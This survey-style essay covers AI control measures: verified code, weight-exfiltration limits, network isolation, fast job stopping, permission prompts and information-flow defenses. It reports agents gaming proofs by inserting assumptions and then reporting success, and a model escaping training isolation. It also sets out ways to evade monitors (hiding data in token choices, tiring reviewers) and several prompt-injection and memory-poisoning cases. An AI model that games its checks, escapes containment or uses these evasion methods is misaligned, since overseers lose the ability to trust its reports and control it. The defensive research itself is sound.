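Smaller projects also need less money and labor than before. *Vero* (2026) measures how well agents can produce complete, verified code repositories. When agents had to write both code and proofs, the best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, cost $106 per finished repository, compared with $182 to $464 for the others. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote and verified security software with roughly 20 to 40 times less human effort than doing it by hand. That estimate is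 based on a single comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of a junior developer's time.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make specifications easier to write. In September 2026, DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, announced that Claude had used the group's platform to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on what it means for centuries, but very little software has a specification that short, with a meaning so widely agreed on.

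In Philipp's project, the agent swapped two inputs to the encryption key calculation in one program for secure remote connections. The code passed every proof because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with a widely used independent program.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the xv6 project's world model, the official mathematical description of the processor. The description allowed one processor core to restore access to a piece of memory after another core had removed it. They noticed the error because it prevented them from completing a proof, and they could have missed an error that made a proof easier.

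Agents may also pass verification by reducing what the verifier has to prove. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted commands telling the verifier to assume them, and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent later began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof instead. Philipp couldn't ban that outright, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, needs the exemption.

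## Physical and network limits on powerful AI models

AI control aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if its intentions are bad, so the safeguards have to work against a model that is trying to defeat them. Many safeguards rely on someone correctly inferring the model's intentions from its words or actions, but a few depend on something a machine can check, such as how many bytes leave a data center or whether any network route leads to the internet. These limits need much shorter specifications than a verified kernel does, though a short specification can also be wrong.

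### Limiting how much data can leave

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's gates or monitors. But the weights of a large model take up a lot of storage space, which helps the defender.

In a May 2025 report on its security measures for model weights, Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its network. In its announcement, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, the company said it expected the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems."

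If the weights have size W and at most r can leave per day, moving them takes at least

W / r days.

The table assumes weights of 1,000 GB and an attacker who uses the whole allowance. These are not any company's real figures.

| Case | Data to move | Permitted per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High limit | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 day |
| Medium limit | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 10 days |
| Low limit | 1,000 GB | 10 GB | 100 days |
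| Low limit, weights compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | 10 GB | 25 days |
| Low limit on each of 10,000 servers | 1,000 GB | 100,000 GB in total | 14 minutes |

The last row shows how easily a developer can apply a limit to each server when it should apply to the total across all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who takes control of 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights.

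Encrypting or disguising the data doesn't change the count, so it doesn't help the attacker. However, the limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need. If an average answer takes 2 kilobytes, 500 million answers a day add up to 1,000 GB, which puts the attacker in the same position as in the first row. The limit also doesn't protect small pieces of data such as passwords, which are only a few bytes long.

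A network limit also doesn't stop someone who can change it or carry a disk out of the building. Anthropic's policy covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but excludes sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes this passage while arguing that the company probably falls short of its own standard.

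### Checking that an answer came from the model

An attacker who controls a busy server can hide a model's weights inside ordinary answers, because the server's software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely, the attacker can pick the first to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The answer still reads normally, so a filter for strange text will miss the hidden data.

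The software's random choices are reproducible, though. They come from a starting number called a seed, and a second computer with the same model, text and seed should pick the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues build a check on this:

1. A separate server that passes answers on to customers logs every question, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these at random and works out which tokens the model should have produced.
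3. If the differences exceed a set threshold, the company's security team investigates.

Checking costs less than writing the answer did, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in parallel.

An exact match between two runs would be an ideal property to check, but the hardware doesn't guarantee one. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens from honest servers, depending on the model, and at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers.

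Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server with that seed would be to produce each token, and flag tokens that fall below a threshold. An attacker who wants to stay undetected can hide information only in the variation that the threshold tolerates. For the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that this limits an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information they could otherwise send, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a 1,000 GB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

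The two limits multiply. With a cap of 100 GB a day as well, the theft would take

1,000 / (100 × 0.005) = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years. By then the stolen model might be worth very little.

The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The difference could mean up to a hundred times as many false alarms for a security team to review.

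#### What the check assumes

The verification server and the logs must be free from tampering, and the attacker must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no side channel, such as the timing of the answers.

Another exception, more important for AI control, is that the check can't catch a model that leaks data as part of its normal behavior. The check compares the server's output with what a trusted copy of the model would produce. This catches a tampered server, but if the model itself leaks data, the copy would produce the same output. The upload limit doesn't have this gap because it counts all bytes, regardless of how they were chosen.

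#### A patient attacker

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a simple version of the earlier rule, which raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. It never detected an attacker who could see the model's probabilities but not the seed, yet it raised an alarm on every simulated stream of honest answers. A token counted as dangerous only if it was both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top eight choices. The attacker always picked tokens near the top of the model's ranking, while rounding errors in honest answers occasionally produced tokens from further down.

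The paper's own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, if the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to calibrate it. It caught every stream from the same attacker, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

An attacker who knows the seed can do better by changing tokens only where honest servers often disagree too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection in every simulated stream of 250 answers. At that rate, stealing 1,000 GB of weights would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers of the length used in the test.

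### Why "read-only" access still sends data

To stop short messages as well, a developer has to control whether the model can reach the outside world at all. A tempting rule is "read-only" web access, which lets the model fetch pages but not post, upload or log in. A program can enforce this by checking each request's type.

The rule is precise and easy to check, but it doesn't prevent all outbound messages, because a page request can carry data in its address, as it could in ChatGPT.

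A model can also leave data on a website for others to find. Suppose a public website displays its visitors' recent searches. A model in one test could search for a phrase that encodes an answer, and a model in another test, supposedly isolated from the first, could read the phrase in the list. This lets the first model send the second a message even though both only fetch pages.

In the notation used earlier, P is the set of requests that only fetch something, and S is the set of requests that reveal nothing to outsiders. A request to a live website always reveals at least that someone made it, so S contains no live requests. Limiting the model to a fixed list of addresses would reduce the leak to a few bits per request, as with the link check, but wouldn't eliminate it.

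OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal cybersecurity tests its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI tightened its network controls after that incident. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company designed the new controls so that breaking into one component would not be enough to reach the internet.

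Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a remaining gap in these limits. In a training task on September 20, an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a hole in the filter on lookups to DNS, the directory service that had also let data out of ChatGPT's code environment in February, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for such documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning training run continues.

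OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI has since barred live internet access during frontier training, a rule that its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out in November.

The three rules differ in what they leave open.

| Rule | What a program or engineer checks | What can still get out |
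|---|---|---|
| Read-only web access | Each request only fetches something | Anything the model writes into an address |
| Web pages come from a stored copy | Page requests go to the copy | Data in other traffic, such as DNS lookups |
| No live internet access | No route leads from the training environment to the internet | Data that escapes through a flaw in the isolation |

The third rule is the simplest to state, but someone still has to show that a large computer network follows it. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. A search like this can't prove that no routes remain. The strictest alternative is an air gap, meaning that no network connects the machines to the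 outside. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this as an option for their verification server.

OpenAI reported in August that the stronger isolation requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and many jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment. A model that trains only on stored pages may also get less practice with websites that change or respond to what it does.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

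If isolation fails, the developer needs a way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

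The property here is "this job currently has permission to run", which a program can look up. If Control Room crashes or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The airline gates did the opposite. Refusing by default suits a training run because, unlike a moving car, it can stop without danger.

The decision to stop a job still depends largely on learned judgment, because models that examine another model's reasoning and actions raise most of the alarms. OpenAI has made one trigger narrower. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

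The September escape shows why the link between alarm and halt matters. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt that took 35 seconds, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the escape.

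### Who takes over

When a model or server hits one of these limits, control passes to an operator on the developer's staff rather than to an end user. A training run has no end user. On a compromised server, the person sending the questions may be the thief, and Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker can control those questions completely.

Operators also have the logs and the authority to stop the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, just as the eBPF verifier rejects a program it can't show is safe.

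A connection of one gigabit per second could upload 225 GB in half an hour, more than a fifth of the weights in the earlier example. An upload limit of 10 GB a day, spread evenly over the day, would reduce that to about 0.2 GB. The same limit would have allowed only about 1 GB during the two and a half hours in September, although a short message to a chatbot would still have got through.

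## When the check fails: asking the user, refusing or trying another way

Someone using an office or coding agent has much less information to decide with than the operator of a training run. They usually get a short prompt in the middle of other work, with buttons to allow or reject the action. A sound check sends every action that would cause the named harm to the fallback, so the protection is only as good as the fallback. Most agents, unlike a moving car, can safely wait, so their designers have several options for the fallback.

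### How often people stop a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people respond to permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

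The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own files might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on commands that were clearly dangerous. The same type of classifier missed 17% rather than 11% on real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

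Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user might approve just as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently do push back on some requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, though, rather than because they have spotted a danger. About 62% of users have avoided prompts by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or using the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

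Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

### What happened with browser warnings

Older research on web browsers suggests that people are more attentive to warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encryption. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work, contrary to popular opinion and earlier research.

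These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. They measure how often people continued, whether or not that was a mistake, and they describe browsers from more than a decade ago. Still, the difference has plausible explanations. A browser displayed these warnings only when it had a specific reason to suspect a site, whereas a coding agent may display much the same prompt for a harmless command as for a disastrous one. Users can also usually leave a suspicious website with little inconvenience, while rejecting a command can hold up their own work. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings people see.

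### The 1,000 actions again

In the earlier worked example, the property stopped 100 of 1,000 actions, of which 10 were harmful and 90 harmless. Suppose all 100 go to a user who catches a share c of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that go through is then

10 × (1 − c).

The table borrows values of c from other settings, so it's only an illustration.

| Source of the rate | Share caught | Harmful actions that go through, out of 10 |
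|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 9.5 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 8.3 |
| Firefox users shown malware and phishing warnings | 90% | 1.0 |

At the testers' overall rate, 8 or 9 of the 10 harmful actions go through, even though the check stopped every one of them.

The property reduces harm only if people judge prompts better when they see 100 instead of 1,000. If the user would catch the same share of harmful actions either way, they would miss the same 8 or 9 with or without the property.

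### Would people read rarer prompts?

Designers of systems such as FLOWSH, which needs far fewer approvals than an ordinary sandbox, hope that users will pay more attention to the prompts that remain. But testers in Anthropic's study approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, which suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because prompts aren't rare even early in a busy session, and testers may have brought a habit of approving them from their daily work.

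Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the idea more directly. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or reject all 18. A second group saw only the 10 that a model had picked out, including all seven unrequested ones. Unrequested actions therefore made up 39% of the first group's prompts and 70% of the second's, but the second group wasn't stricter. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second 53.9%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of 34 and 44.

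A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the third group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case. But "ask" clearly protected them less than "never" would have. Every attempt to read private data in the simulation was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking anything the user had requested, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

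Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The participants also had no real money or data at stake.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models fatigue mathematically. After ℓ prompts, a reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

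where C is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points with each one, and from the 65th onward catches only one dangerous action in five. The last third of the 100 prompts in the worked example would go to a reviewer in that state. In Turan's simulation with this capacity, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan assumed the shape of this curve rather than measuring it, and Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even when fresh.

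An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. In the simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a guard that sends 88% of them to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A guard that checks a narrow property may be especially vulnerable to this because its false alarms are predictable. If every unlisted address triggers a question, an attacker can plant text that leads the agent to request dozens of harmless unlisted addresses before the malicious one.

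### What a prompt should tell the user

Permission prompts often don't show what the user needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of these. A prompt usually displays a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script does. Users could more easily answer a question about the effect, such as whether the program may read the private key they log in with.

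*Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), suggests that people respond to concrete signs of trouble. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed a defect when it made the automated checks fail. When the checks passed despite the defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Participants were reviewing finished code rather than approving actions, so the result applies only loosely to permission prompts.

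A failed check can supply a concrete sign of this kind, because the program can identify which fact was missing. Instead of "Allow this email?", the prompt could read "This address comes from a supplier's message, not from you or your contacts." This helps most when the user has information the program lacks, such as whether Bob really has a new address, and much less when the user has no better information, as with a web address in which an agent has encoded private data.

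Yan's participants saw prompts with the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and they blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Better prompts may be part of the reason, but Yan's participants also had no coding project to finish and judged different kinds of action. A proper test would show similar users the same dangerous actions with different prompts.

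Knowing about the dangers of coding agents doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way as those who didn't. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they don't show that displaying a diff would make anyone more careful. Developers were least cautious about access to the internet and connected tools, the main routes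 by which data leaves.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that prompts make clear what an action would do and whether the user could reverse it. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may simply be tired.

A company can measure how attentive its users are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Anthropic's study did much the same with its altered prompts. The result would give the company a value of c for its own users, as long as the planted errors resemble the real danger.

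### Refusing and letting the agent try again

A refusal keeps the guarantee because nobody can approve the action by mistake. Like the airline gates, auto mode returns each denial to the agent. Anthropic adds an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block, so the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm.

This works only if the gate also covers other ways of causing the same harm. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, restrictions on an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to its shell commands. An agent that couldn't read a protected file with its file reader could print it from the command line. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. A user who rejects a command to delete a folder probably doesn't want the agent to delete it some other way.

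Some tasks can't be done with permitted actions, so a designer has to decide when the agent should stop trying. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. When the agent runs unattended, the software ends the process instead. Anthropic describes the limits as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

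Limits like these suit a check with few false alarms. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 denials. The property in the worked example stops one action in ten, so it would reach 20 after about 200 actions, and the user would soon be answering prompts again.

The escalation rule also has a weakness. If a compromised agent keeps attempting a forbidden action, the classifier refuses three times and then the decision passes to a person, who may be much easier to get past. Ending the process avoids this but loses any unfinished work. Anthropic makes approval harder for some actions. It instructs the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

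### Holding changes for one review

Another option is to let the agent work freely on a provisional copy and ask the user once at the end. FLOWSH holds each command's file changes until it has checked them. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds the changes from a whole session. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user keeps or discards the changes. YoloFS also asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, because discarding changes can't undo the reading of a secret.

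This was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In 8 of them, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it. In one case, a program meant to tidy the code's layout deleted two documents, and the agent restored them. In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage as normal. One deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and only the final review could have saved the folder. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects.

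On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 permission requests per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, with about the same success rate. This count leaves out the final review. Software answered the prompts, so the tests don't show whether a person would spot a deleted folder in a long list of changes. The high rejection rate for plans suggests people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones. But 55% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write.

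As FLOWSH's separate treatment of network requests showed, delayed review doesn't work for anything that has already left the machine.

### Who can overrule whom

A designer could send the actions that fail the property to a classifier instead of a person. In the worked example, the classifier would block at most one of the 90 harmless actions. It would miss the same one or two harmful actions with or without the property, because all 10 reach it either way. The only benefits of adding the property are that the classifier has 900 fewer actions to review and raises three or four fewer false alarms.

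Set notation makes the difference clear. As before, P is the set of actions with the property and S is the set of actions free of the named harm. Let C be the set of actions the classifier approves. If the classifier can approve what the property stopped, the actions that run are

P ∪ C,

which may include harmful ones. If an action needs both approvals, the actions that run are

P ∩ C ⊆ P ⊆ S,

so the guarantee survives any mistake by the classifier. The classifier can then catch other harms that the property doesn't cover.

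*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that follows the second rule, though it automatically rewrites a model's instructions rather than managing agent permissions. One model proposes a change, fixed checks test it, and a second model grades it. The second model can reject a change that passed the checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. After three failed attempts, the system stops and restores the last good version.

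Six of the 13 rejections and reversals that Wahi logged involved changes that had passed both the fixed checks and the grading model but made performance worse. In one case, the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reversed these changes after a test run showed the decline, which it could do because nothing irreversible had happened. Wahi also found that some proposals failed only because the proposing model had been given different limits from the ones the checks enforced, so an agent needs to be told the actual limits.

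Anthropic's tester data show how much it matters, when a person is involved, whether blocks or approvals can be overruled. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The following figures combine the separate decisions of the testers and the classifier.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Both the classifier and the tester must approve | 943 (89.6%) |
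| The classifier decides alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| The tester decides alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The tester can overrule the classifier's blocks | 137 (13.0%) |

A tester who knew that the classifier had objected might have been more careful, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. But on these commands, requiring a second approval from a person added almost no protection, and letting that person overrule the classifier could have removed most of the protection it gave.

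The main fallbacks compare roughly as follows for the 1,000 actions. The figures use the rates given above and assume that a refused agent cannot cause the same harm in a way the check doesn't cover.

| What happens to actions without the property | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions stopped | Prompts for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides | 8 or 9 | About 3 | 100 |
| The system refuses, and the agent tries another way | 0 | 90 | 0 |
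| A classifier decides | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| The system refuses, and a classifier also reviews the rest | 0 | About 94 | 0 |

Refusing is therefore better when the harm is serious and irreversible and the agent can usually find another way. Asking the user makes more sense when the harm is small or the user knows the missing fact.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

Even a careful decision gives little protection if the agent then does something else. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, consider a person who reviews an agent's proposed code change and approves adding it to the main project. If the agent holds the credential for that step, it can go ahead without the approval or alter the code afterwards. Their design prevents this in four steps:

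1. The system records which approvals the planned action needs and which version of the organization's rules applies.
2. The reviewer sees a fixed set of evidence, such as the code change and the test results.
3. The system writes the decision to a log that accepts only additions, together with a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of exactly what the reviewer approved.
4. A separate component, the only one with the credential, compares the log with the pending action. It proceeds only if the fingerprint, the version of the rules and the steps actually taken all match.

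If anyone changes a single character of the code after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the component refuses to act. This makes "a person approved exactly this code" a checkable property. As with the monitor in *Agenra*, the check can't show that the person was right, so it also passes when somebody approves a change without reading it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues allow an approval to be reused only if the new case matches the old one on every recorded detail that matters, and the system must then write a new record. Many agents reuse approvals far more loosely. For example, Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that asks the user to approve a single edit to one file and offers to stop asking about any command that begins with "sed -i". Such a command can edit any file the agent has access to.

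One test of reusing earlier human decisions covered 271,035 recorded cases from code review, translation and writing assistance. Exact matching would have saved only 0.9% of code reviews. It would have saved 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but in about 38% of those cases the earlier decision differed from the one the person actually made. A looser rule let short translations skip review if they seemed low-risk, and in about 63% of the cases it added, the recorded human decision was different. An earlier approval can therefore be a poor guide to the next decision, even when a program classes the two cases as alike.

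This was a replay of old records, and nobody has yet compared the design with a working approval system. The design also requires keeping the credential away from the agent. Coding agents typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so they could carry out the action without going through the check.

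## What the property leaves out and what it blocks

A gate can enforce its property perfectly and still let an attacker harm the user in some other way. It can also block so much legitimate work that people turn it off. The best measurements of both problems come from agents that use information-flow control.

### Harms that break no rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an invoice for $500, and planted text in the invoice tells the agent to report a total of $50. The agent reads the right file, calls no extra tool and sends nothing to outsiders, so rules about actions don't catch the attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) call this content-only manipulation in *The Devil is in the Context*, because the attack changes only the content of the agent's actions.

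Some content-only attacks change the recipient or amount of a payment, which a policy can check. A false sentence in an answer is much harder to check. In one test case, the user asks who is invited to an event, and the planted text contains an instruction to add a line naming the attacker as the contact for "cloud file support". The user still gets the guest list, so a check that the agent finished its task would also pass.

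A model's text output alone can leak data. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line program that used a language model to answer questions about a spreadsheet. A planted cell led the model to write customer data inside a sequence of control characters. The macOS Terminal interpreted the sequence and sent the data out in a DNS lookup. The model called no tools, so a gate on tool calls would have had nothing to check.

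An attacker can also exploit a step that the task needs. Many websites display cookie notices, and a browser agent has to deal with them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack that uses a fake notice. An extra check on what the agent saw had trouble telling fake notices from real ones. Narrow versions of such checks missed attacks, while broader ones blocked legitimate work and greatly reduced utility.

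### When the task is to follow a document

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe an agent called Randori. It runs in LLMbda, a small programming language whose information-flow guarantees they proved in Lean. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

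The real file and the attacker's version come from the same place, so they have the same label, and the user's request authorizes a payment based on either one. A rule based only on labels must therefore allow both payments or block both. Telling the files apart would require reading the text and judging whether it looks suspicious, which is the judgment that information-flow control was meant to avoid. Garby and colleagues call this a "semantic limit" of such defenses.

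Chang and colleagues give the simpler example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

Garby and colleagues also point to the attacks that remained in tests of four systems: Randori, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, which restricts what agent-written code may access. CaMeL's developers counted two successful attacks in their own tests. One was the payment case, which they consider outside the threats CaMeL addresses. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text, and AgentDojo's scoring program counted the quotation as a successful attack. The same scoring problem explains TACIT's only failure in 1,926 trials and one of the cases FIDES's developers set aside.

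This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because neither case appears in all four sets of results, the hotel case is largely a scoring error, and all four teams used the same benchmark. But the argument about the two payment files doesn't depend on test results, and it applies to any system that decides from labels alone.

Tasks of this kind can also defeat the protection of planning in advance. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with CaMeL's policies turned off, the planning model wrote a program that had a branch for each available tool and chose among them based on the file's text. The attacker could then select the agent's actions even though the agent followed its plan.

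### Errors in labels and policies

Information-flow control also fails if someone labels an attacker's text as trusted. A company may trust all internal email, even though an employee could plant instructions in it. Chang and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a researcher added invisible text to a "skill", a package of instructions for agents, from OpenAI's curated collection. A user who installed the skill would normally trust it, and Claude could read and follow the hidden instructions.

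Data can also lose its label when an agent stores it in memory. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to store a malicious rule, which affected later conversations. Systems that store labels with the data, such as SPA and FLOWSH, can prevent this if every route into memory preserves the label.

The tracking software may have errors of its own. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could lose a label when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text. They also found a leak of a kind that researchers first described in the 1970s. Here is a version of it, in which the account balance is secret:

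```
rich = True
unsure = True
if balance > 10000: unsure = False
if unsure: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "The user is rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the program skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program assigns it a value that depends on a secret, or assigns it any value inside a branch that depends on one. Because the program skipped that assignment, CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` and lets the email go out. If the balance is lower, the program sets `rich` to false and sends no email. The attacker can therefore tell whether the balance is above 10,000 by whether the email arrives.

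The proofs for Randori rule out this type of error in its interpreter, but they assume that the developer labels every source correctly and puts a check in every sensitive tool.

### Label creep

A system can avoid some of these failures by labelling more data as secret or untrusted, but that makes label creep worse and blocks more work. If an agent remembers everything it has read, one sensitive input marks everything it does afterwards as sensitive.

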